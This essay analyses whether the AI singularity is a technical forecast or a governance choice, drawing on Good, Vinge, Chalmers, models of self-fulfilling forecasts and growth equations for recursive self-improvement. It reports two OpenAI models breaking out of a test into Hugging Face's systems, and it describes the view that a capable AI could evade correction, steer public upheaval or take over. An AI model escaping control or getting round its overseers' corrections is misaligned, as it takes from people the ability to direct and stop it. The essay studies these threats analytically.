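# The singularity: a technical forecast or a choice about how technology is governed?

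## What "the singularity" means and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too deep for humans to predict or direct. For decades, mainly futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea, but by 2026 the heads of large AI companies were using the word to describe the present. "We're now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. He predicted that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

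Altman's statement combines a factual claim, a forecast and a value judgement. Whether AI has crossed some threshold can be measured once someone defines the threshold. Predicting what happens next requires a theory of causes. Judging whether the result is "hugely positive" also depends on what one wants from the world and whose lives count.

Even the factual question of when the singularity begins is hard to settle. Altman opened his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he said humanity was in the singularity, and in December that it was "on the eve" of it, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Taken literally, these statements move the event from the past to the present to the future in eighteen months. Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable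 threshold, so nobody can prove Altman wrong. Other industry leaders are no more exact. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed that "We are in the Singularity", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed us in its "foothills", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a mathematician and computing pioneer who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which he wrote "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

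Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, overstated Ulam's sentence when he wrote in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity. Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation from memory, wrote only of the appearance of approaching a singularity, and did not mention thinking machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the term popular, noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

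The argument about machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. People now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better successors, which then do the same.

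Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a book extract that Gizmodo published, James Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition. Good himself leaves it out in the conclusions of the same paper, where he judges it "more probable than not" that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century and that it will be the last invention people need make.

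Good was unsure whether the machine would benefit humanity. He took a colleague's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at perhaps a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". The human race might survive indefinitely with its help, or might become redundant. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good made the best-known forecast in the field, and he also had a policy for it. He thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict (Good, 1962).

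Good argued that because the machine *could* design a better one, an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion depends on two further conditions. First, each improvement must make the next one easy enough to find, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts in "Against the singularity hypothesis", a paper that Riley Harris has summarised. Second, somebody must decide to let the machine do the designing. Good was more candid about this decision in his 1959 version, where he says that people can put the machine "to work" on a better machine.

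### Three meanings of one word

Much confusion comes from people using "singularity" for different things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated three.

Accelerating change is the claim that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so that each century brings more change than the one before. The strong form of the claim says that this acceleration follows smooth curves, which people can use to predict when future advances will happen. Yudkowsky's main example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

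An intelligence explosion is the loop Good described. In its strong form, which borrows from nuclear fission, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If a hundred improvements lead to ninety more, and those to eighty-one, the process stops after about a thousand in all, but if a hundred lead to a hundred and ten, it grows until it meets some physical limit. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the idea by how much of the industry has to be in the loop. A software explosion needs only better AI software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs better chip production as well, which has the longest delays because it requires building factories. The difference between writing code and building a factory matters a great deal to anyone hoping to intervene.

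The last meaning, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. To know where a chess computer such as Deep Blue will move, you would have to play at its level. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can similarly predict what a world with minds smarter than ours will be like.

These claims support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's curves of computing power to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what nobody can predict if the horizon thesis is right. They are also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds take over the research. Journalists still mix the meanings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible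 to predict, although Kurzweil himself makes dated predictions. Altman's version is gradual and begins while people are in control and life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new ability of AI can then count as another sign that the transformation has come. This makes Altman's claim hard to test.

Eden thinks the accounts have more in common than this suggests. On his reading, all careful versions combine acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity, with the black hole as the metaphor for the discontinuity. An observer outside a black hole's event horizon cannot see in, and nothing that has crossed it can come back. The metaphor combines losing the ability to predict with losing the ability to direct, but either can happen without the other. Deep Blue's opponents could not predict its moves, but its engineers could switch it off. Astronomers can predict an eclipse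 to the second but cannot stop it. Much of the argument over the singularity is about whether a failure of prediction would lead to a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems.

It is also not settled whether AI meets any of these definitions now. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement because humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) went further and argued that present systems cannot make themselves smarter at all, because a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends. That objection does not address Good's argument, which requires a machine to design its successor, not to rewrite itself while running. They also say that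 every round of improvement still takes place within a loop that humans start, which does bear on Good's argument.

### Forecasts, choices and the words for them

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, such as that it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. Nobody in Leeds can prevent the rain. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if people adopt a stated policy, such as that the drive to the hospital will take twenty minutes longer if the council closes the bridge. If the council reads this and leaves the bridge open, the prediction was still sound, and it was useful because the council could act on it. Many statements about AI sound like forecasts of the first kind but depend on unstated assumptions about which policies people will adopt.

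A claim is value-laden when it rests partly on judgements about what is good or important, so that facts alone cannot settle it. For example, two neighbours may agree on what a new bypass cost and how it changed journey times, and still disagree about whether it was worth the money.

Framing means describing a situation in a way that emphasizes some features and options over others. For example, a butcher can label the same mince 90% lean or 10% fat. Riemer and Peter object to the phrase "agent going rogue", which people used after two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They argue that the phrase shifts blame from OpenAI's engineering to the technology. Calling the same episode a security failure leads people to ask what the company did wrong instead of worrying about machines waking up.

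Steering means deliberately changing the pace, direction or use of a technology. A school does this on a small scale when it lets pupils carry phones but not take them out in class.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. A shopkeeper takes this view when he says that online shopping was always going to empty the high street, whatever the town did. Von Neumann came close to it in 1955, when he wrote that inhibiting one obnoxious technology or another would not resolve the crisis he saw coming, because technologies and the sciences beneath them are too intertwined for anyone to stop one alone. His argument counts against selective bans but leaves open other ways of steering technology.

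### Three questions, three positions

With these terms the dispute breaks into three questions.

1. Will AI reach the threshold?
2. What follows if it does?
3. Can humans still change the answer to either?

Most of the well-known writers treat one of these as a matter for forecasting and another as a matter for choice. Good gave odds on the first, made the second depend on the machine's docility, and proposed a role for the United Nations under the third. Vinge held that human competitiveness makes the singularity unavoidable, but he added in the same essay that "we are the initiators", free to set initial conditions that make some outcomes less harmful than others.

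In an interview in December 2026, Altman called the trend towards AI that can invent what was previously impossible "certain", but he also said that AI companies would need common limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he reached this conclusion with regret. A week earlier, he and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, so that, in the words Sanders quotes, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". If the singularity is the point where people can no longer predict or direct what happens, a limit that preserves those abilities is a plan to prevent it, or at least delay it. Altman also spoke of full self-improvement as a decision, referring to a moment when "we push the button" on it.

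Someone can doubt the first question and still care a great deal about the third. Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer, argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) that the outcomes of AI depend more on the institutions that govern it than on its technical capability, and he proposes tests for when that would stop being true. One test is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, which bears on the threshold. Another is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight, which bears on what humans can still change.

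The positions that people defend differ mainly in which question they put first.

On the forecast view, the singularity is an event to predict. Its timing depends on computing power, algorithms and the returns to research, and a competent forecaster can estimate that timing without judging whether the singularity would be welcome. Human decisions affect the outcome, but forecasters can predict them too, just as traffic models include the behaviour of drivers. On this view, the sensible course is to estimate the odds accurately and prepare.

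On the choice view, the singularity would result from decisions about what to build, how fast and under whose authority. Describing it as something that arrives hides those decisions and may discourage people from contesting them. A predicted date is at best a conditional forecast that omits its condition, and the useful work is to state that condition and ask who gets to change it.

On the escape view, a capable enough system would escape human direction whether its makers had thought of it as a destiny or as a policy, because it could foresee and get around their attempts to correct it. People who hold this view may grant that humans have a choice before such a system exists, but they deny that the choice stays open afterwards.

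## The conceptual argument: can a forecast about human decisions be free of values?

On the forecast view, human decisions are data like any other, and forecasters can predict them without being influenced by their own wishes. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that forecasters have managed this. They argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how history and technology work, and much less about the machines. They leave aside whether a transformation would be good or bad and focus on whether it will happen, a question that comes first logically and that public debate tends to skip. When Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers signed a statement in May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded as though scientists all agreed. Hinton, who said he was "mildly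 depressed", himself attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament.

### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, to arrive and change society profoundly. In the strong form of the view, this change is certain. Vinge held this view in 1983, when he wrote that nobody could yet predict the technical route to the singularity but that the route was "not important". Kurzweil gives the most elaborate argument for it. He thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off, but is succeeded by another with a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. In the weak form, transformation is only likely.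 The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it depend on current trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible, and he thought both conditions were probable but not guaranteed.

The other camp, the "skeptics", is more varied. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect different curves. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks anything subject to competition eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. The American figure has since passed 90%. Strong skeptics think nobody can say much that is useful about technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

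According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions, whether they notice or not:

1. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people recognise it if it were?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stall?

They treat the last of these as a question of whether innovations or bottlenecks multiply faster. If innovations do, the result is a singularity. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks multiply faster, growth stagnates. They cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, the opposite of what transformationalists would expect.

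Fisher and Severini's claim that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions is too strong for the one about innovation. Bloom's figure is evidence about bottlenecks, though inconclusive, and Modis's curve failed against ordinary data. The claim is much more convincing for the question of how far ahead to look, because the answer depends partly on which mistake a person thinks is worse. Someone more worried about missing a catastrophe will take a shaky fifty-year forecast seriously, while someone more worried about wasting public money will ask for better evidence first. They could share all the same data and still disagree, because their values affect how much evidence they require.

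Fisher and Severini also ask where the forecasts come from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini suspect that he brought the same ideas back in, since many of those experts had absorbed them. In the more recent survey, only 31% of the people contacted replied, and the pollsters had recruited about 68% of respondents at conferences they ran.

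Showing why someone believes a forecast does not show that it is false. An umbrella seller who predicts rain may be right, and if he points to a weather chart, his motives are irrelevant because anyone can check the chart. His motives matter when he asks people to take his word for it. Relying on a survey of experts is closer to taking someone's word, so a skewed sample weakens it, while Good's argument about machines that design machines is equally strong whoever repeats it. Fisher and Severini seem to accept this, since they say their aim is "not so much to delegitimize" transformationalism as to show how much its defenders need to establish.

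Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to a machine with so much to offer. Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that this pressure acts only on those who think the machine is coming. A government has a reason to race for AGI if it expects AGI within ten years, but not if it thinks AGI is a fantasy. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

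### Which abilities count as intelligence

Anyone who forecasts a date for AGI must first define AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) reviewed the best-known definitions and concluded that every one depends on some view of what is valuable. They start from the claim that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and judges it to be in good order.

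Definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. Meredith Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their 2023 "levels of AGI", a choice for which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could find no explanation. A system that could run a company's accounts, legal department and research laboratory but could not make coffee in a stranger's home might well be AGI by the charter, but it would fail Wozniak's test. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore agree about every machine that will exist in 2035 and still give different dates for AGI.

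A less obvious choice, made in most definitions, is to measure how well a system achieves whatever goals it has, but not whether it can judge which goals are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this steers researchers towards machines that optimise what their designers ask for and cannot object. Whether people should want machines that can object is not a technical question.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, name two mistakes that follow. One is the "illusion of consensus", where people who use the same word assume they share a goal. The other is "presuming value-neutrality", where people treat a goal as purely technical although it involves political, social or ethical choices. They accept the disagreement itself but think researchers should have it openly and about specific goals.

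This is only a limited problem for forecasting. Once someone fixes a definition, such as the ability to make coffee, it is a matter of fact whether and when a machine meets it. Whether people can build a machine that designs better machines also does not depend on what they call it.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most detailed version of this reply in *The Singularity* (2010). He suggests measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. That removes much of the force of Fisher and Severini's question about non-biological intelligence. He then restates the argument without the word "intelligence". Suppose people can build a system with more of some capacity G, say programming ability, than they have themselves, and systems with more G are at least proportionately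 better at creating systems with still more. Suppose also that large enough gains in G bring gains in some other capacity H, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Then, if nothing intervenes, G explodes and H rises with it.

Values still determine which H is worth forecasting, but not whether the forecast for that H is true. Chalmers describes H as a capacity "that we care about", and his candidates include doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. He finds it more plausible that an explosion would extend to science than to happiness.

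According to the 2024 paper, however, shared standards tend to change what they measure, as university rankings have done, because organisations build their budgets and routines around them. If laboratories take "economically valuable work" as the target, they will build machines for paid work, and forecasts about those machines will come true sooner than forecasts about machines for the kitchen. This effect is limited, because a popular definition can influence which feasible machines get funded but cannot make an impossible one feasible.

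### Shared pictures of the future

People who forecast AI usually start from a whole picture of where the world is heading rather than from definitions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) call this a "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff's term for a vision of a desirable future that a group shares and builds institutions around. They compared three texts. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. In the second, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants research to serve the needs of marginalised communities. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses in that future, what part science plays, and how much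 room people have to change course.

The three texts agree on very little, but Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all of them treat the future as settled unless people adopt one particular remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, Andreessen's is free markets without interference from regulators, and DAIR's is a transfer of power over research to the communities it affects. Oldenburg and Papyshev therefore call all three texts deterministic.

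The label "determinist" doesn't fit these texts very well. "Extinction, unless governments stop development" is a conditional forecast, and there would be no point in publishing it, or in asking for an off switch, if governments had no choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev's objection that each text allows for only one remedy is stronger, because a reader who accepts any of the texts will see two possible futures where there may be dozens. But their evidence is thin, with only one text per group, and they acknowledge that they have not traced how such ideas reach policymakers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are unusually open about mixing forecasts with advice, presenting "AI as Normal Technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

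Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims about runaway growth and tipping points, but little about infrastructure, the power of large companies or how people would respond. They think this gap matters because regulators attend to the futures that seem plausible to them and ignore the rest. If they are right about the gap, many of these forecasts leave out human decisions rather than predict them.

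James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a harsher accusation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. When Sam Altman or Elon Musk warns about superintelligence while racing to build it, O'Sullivan writes, "we're seeing politics masked as predictions". He points out that since the mid-20th century researchers have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify investment now but far enough away to put off accountability.

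O'Sullivan makes two claims, and the one about motives is weaker. People can profit from a correct forecast, and some who hold this one gave something up for it, like Hinton, who left Google over his fears about AI. O'Sullivan's history is also unreliable in places. He credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design, but that idea is not in Ulam's account.

O'Sullivan's claim about resources could hold even if every executive were sincere. Investors put in money because AGI seems near. Researchers join the laboratories where the money is, and governments hold back regulation so as not to handicap their own companies. Other approaches to AI then lose funding and staff, and the future comes to resemble the prediction. O'Sullivan's case for calling inevitability "manufactured" depends heavily on how much these expectations change the outcome, which he doesn't estimate.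 If half as many people had expected AGI, it might come two years later, twenty years later, or never.

### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers found a way to keep human choice in view without having to predict it. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at the human level or above, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three steps, and he qualifies each of them with the words "absent defeaters":

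1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

The conclusion, with the same qualification, is that AI++ will exist within centuries.

Any prediction is safe if it comes with the words "unless something stops it", so Chalmers defined a defeater narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban would be a defeater. Diminishing returns, where each gain in intelligence makes the next one smaller, would not be, because if returns diminish fast enough, the machines lack that capacity and the argument is wrong.

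Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, where somebody is unwilling to continue developing more intelligent AI or actively prevents it. The unwilling party could be humanity or an AI+ that sees no advantage in creating its own replacement. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all.

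The best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion is a conditional forecast, and the main condition is that people choose to proceed. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster must also estimate how likely the conditions are to hold. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 0.9 without defeaters and zero with any. If the chance of no defeater is 0.5, the chance of an explosion is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the chance of no defeater is 0.1, it is 0.09. A forecaster who quotes only the result has mixed a judgement about machines (the 0.9) with a judgement mostly about politics (the chance of no defeater).

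Someone on the forecast side could reply that politics is predictable too, and Chalmers offers some support. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they asked whether the government might prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. That is a reasonable forecast about a decision, but it also illustrates Fisher and Severini's worry, since the expectation that others would build the machine was the whole reason given for not stopping it. If officers in a rival country reason the same way about America, each country builds the machine because it expects the other to, which makes both forecasts correct.

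Chalmers uses the forecast as a reason to start making choices. He asks how people could improve the odds of a good outcome, for example by building systems that answer questions but have no goals of their own, or by shaping the values of early systems so that their successors inherit them. He warns that competition may lead people to ignore such constraints.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

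Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of rain, can change what they predict, because people can read them and act on them. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named one version of this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, quotes his definition: "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In his imaginary example, depositors at a sound bank hear a rumour that it is unsound and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. In the broader sense, a self-fulfilling forecast is any prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it, whether or not it was false to begin with.

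A forecast can also be self-defeating. A warning of heavy traffic on the motorway can send so many drivers onto other roads that the motorway stays clear. If every announcement changes the outcome, it is unclear whether any announcement can be right.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, who was writing about election polls, showed that a published forecast can remain correct after people react to it, under the fairly mild condition that the resulting probability doesn't jump as the forecast changes. Let p be the probability that the forecaster publishes, and let f(p) be the probability that results once people have read it and reacted. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. On a graph of f(p) against p, the curve cannot start below the diagonal f(p) = p or end above it, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A curve without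 jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and any value of p where they meet is a self-consistent forecast.

In an invented example, a respected panel publishes a probability p that AI will pass an agreed danger threshold within ten years. The public takes more precautions when the figure is higher, so the true probability becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. If the panel ignores this reaction, it publishes 0.8, the risk if nobody worries. People take fright, and the true probability drops to 0.4. The panel corrects its figure to 0.4, people relax, and the probability rises to 0.6. Further corrections give 0.5, then 0.55, and so on, approaching the one figure that is still correct after it is published. That figure solves p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p is about 0.53.

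In this case the forecasters' values need not affect the number. A panel of optimists and a panel of pessimists, if honest and competent, would both publish 0.53. The public's values affect how it reacts to the forecast, since the 0.5 in the formula stands for how much people fear the threshold and what they would give up to avoid it. The forecasters' values affect whether they stay honest. Announcing certainty (p = 1) would lower the real risk to 0.3, so a forecaster who regards the threshold as a catastrophe has a motive to exaggerate and must decide whether accuracy matters more than safety.

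Now suppose that belief attracts investment, as O'Sullivan describes, rather than precautions. Let f(p) be 0.1 whenever p is below 0.3, because investors stay away and little happens, and 0.9 whenever p is above 0.6, because everybody invests. Between those points it rises in a straight line. The self-consistent forecasts are now 0.1, 0.42 and 0.9, but the middle one is unstable. If the panel publishes 0.45 by mistake, the result is 0.5. Publishing 0.5 then gives 0.63, and publishing 0.63 gives 0.9. If the panel publishes 0.40 instead, the same process gives 0.37, then 0.28, then 0.1.

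Any of the three forecasts would be accurate if published, so the panel cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. A stricter scoring rule, such as the standard Brier score, doesn't help much. It penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. The expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.42 and 0.09 for either 0.1 or 0.9, which counts against 0.42 but leaves the other two tied. Publishing 0.9 leads to a world that very probably crosses the threshold, while publishing 0.1 leads to one that very probably does not. If the panel knows this, it cannot publish a single figure without taking part in the decision.

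So whether a forecast about human decisions can be free of values depends on the shape of f. For an eclipse, f is flat because nobody's beliefs affect the outcome. For a perpetual-motion machine, f is zero however many people believe in it. This restates the feasibility reply, since belief can influence funding, staffing and legislation but can't change the laws of physics. For AI, nobody has measured f. The model also overstates forecasters' influence by assuming that the world listens to one panel. There are hundreds of forecasts, and most of them probably change nothing. Experiments can test whether descriptions of AI change behaviour, and by how much.

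Even when no single forecast can be right, forecasters can partly solve the problem by publishing the condition together with the number. Suppose that governments will sign a treaty if the forecast reaches 0.5 and not otherwise, and that the risk is 0.1 with the treaty and 0.9 without it. Here f has a jump, so Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not apply, and no single figure is right. If the panel forecasts 0.9, governments sign and the risk is 0.1, but if it forecasts 0.1, they don't sign and the risk is 0.9. The forecast "0.9 without a treaty, 0.1 with one" remains true whatever governments do, and it gives them the information they need while leaving the decision to them.

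### When society reacts before the threshold

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that people's reaction to AI forecasts could become the most important development. He criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence in small steps as AI takes over work, culture and government. He looks closely at two versions, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that they include only the feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios lose their jobs and their say in government but do very little about it.

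He proposes separating two things that the word "singularity" usually combines. The technological singularity is a threshold in what machines can do. A "social singularity" is a break in how society behaves, which people bring about because they expect the technological one and act as though it were already arriving or inevitable. Their response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulation don't qualify. A social singularity could therefore happen before the technological one and prevent it.

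Jedlička sees early signs of resistance in union demands for rules on AI, including those of American screenwriters in 2023, and in hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data. But he doesn't assume that the resisters win. Workers and firms whose income depends on AI may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while people who have lost work or independence become "anti-AI radicals". He describes one future in which society halts AI before the threshold and another in which it ignores the warnings and the threshold arrives.

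Jedlička's resisters make the curve f slope down, and his loyalists, like Fisher and Severini's racing governments, make it slope up. Both pressures could coexist in the same country, which makes his account more realistic than one with a single trend, but also harder to test. He does not say how to measure whether a response is strong enough to count as a social singularity, so historians might recognise one afterwards, but nobody could identify it at the time. Altman's claims about the technological singularity have the same defect. Jedlička admits that the timing is very hard to predict and that he has not turned his mechanisms into a method for building scenarios. He expects conflict mainly because earlier technologies provoked it, and he offers those cases as guides to thought, not as proof.

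He also concedes that AI systems might attempt a takeover independently of any public debate, and nothing in his paper rules this out. This concession matters more to the escape view than to his own argument. In a footnote, he suggests that a sufficiently advanced system with enough data might foresee social upheavals better than people can, and might trigger or steer them. If so, the system would partly cause the public's reaction to a forecast.

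## Mathematical models of self-improving AI and of competing developers

Nobody has measured how much belief in AI progress produces AI progress. Forecasters have a stronger case with a different feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, because researchers can at least try to quantify each step. If that loop is strong enough, very fast growth follows, and the only assumption forecasters need to make about people is that they keep the loop running.

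### The growth equation

The usual equation is dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, k is the effort applied, and r is the returns to improvement, or how much progress speeds up as A rises. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. With r = 0.5, A reaches 4 after four years. With r = 1, it reaches about 7.4, which is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. With r = 1.5, it reaches 4 after two years, 16 after three and 64 after three and a half. It then passes every finite number before the end of the fourth year, which mathematicians call a singularity.

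In this model, when r is above 1, the singularity arrives 1/(k(r − 1)) years from the start. Halving the effort, k, doubles whatever time is left. If the singularity is due in year four, halving k at the start delays it until year eight, but halving k in year three delays it by only one year. The singularity still arrives eventually unless k is cut to zero.

Capping an input can remove the singularity altogether. Suppose progress also needs experiments, and a fixed stock of computing power supports at most 4 units of progress a year. The curve with r = 1.5 reaches that speed in year two, when A is 4. A then grows linearly, reaching 12 in year four and 28 in year eight. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a more general model, likewise distinguishes interventions that mainly alter the pace of development from those that change the feedback itself. Someone who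 wants to steer AI therefore has to know which kind of intervention a proposed policy is.

### Why the curve cannot really go to infinity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through this equation and doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, since something will intervene first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls sustained hyperbolic growth (the r > 1 case) a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape. Ord still defends the model, arguing that it could fit for a short time across a huge range of capabilities, which would be enough to matter.

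Ord's more original point is about generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but people or machines have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. A finite number of improvements, however large, adds up to a finite capability. A true singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero.

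In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case where chip speed would become infinite in a finite time. If AI systems run on computer chips and also design the chips, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and by year four there have been infinitely many. In practice the time to build a chip or train a model would reach some minimum, and with any fixed minimum there is no singularity, whatever the value of r.

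Improving in discrete steps keeps A finite, but A can still grow very quickly. If r is again 1.5 and A improves only once a year, A is about 8.8 in year four instead of infinite, but about 4,000 by year eight. People who have to understand and direct such a system would have much the same trouble as if A had become infinite. Ord lists monthly speed limits and enforced pauses among possible restrictions, and this example suggests that a mandatory interval between generations would help most in the early years. Ord also points out that even Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely and expected growth to be faster than exponential but never infinite.

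### Estimates of r

Researchers use r for two different quantities. Both are usually defined using λ, which measures how much progress rises when research effort rises, and β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. One is the exponent in the growth equation, which is 1 + λ − β if AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to A. The other, which many papers report, is the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ.

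If a fixed number of humans do the research, the exponent is only 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. The λ enters when AI systems take over the work. So the value of r depends on a decision to let machines do the research, which Good's argument took for granted, and not only on facts about nature.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought took 1.2 as their central estimate of the ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed it would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These forecasts are conditional on the automation having already happened.

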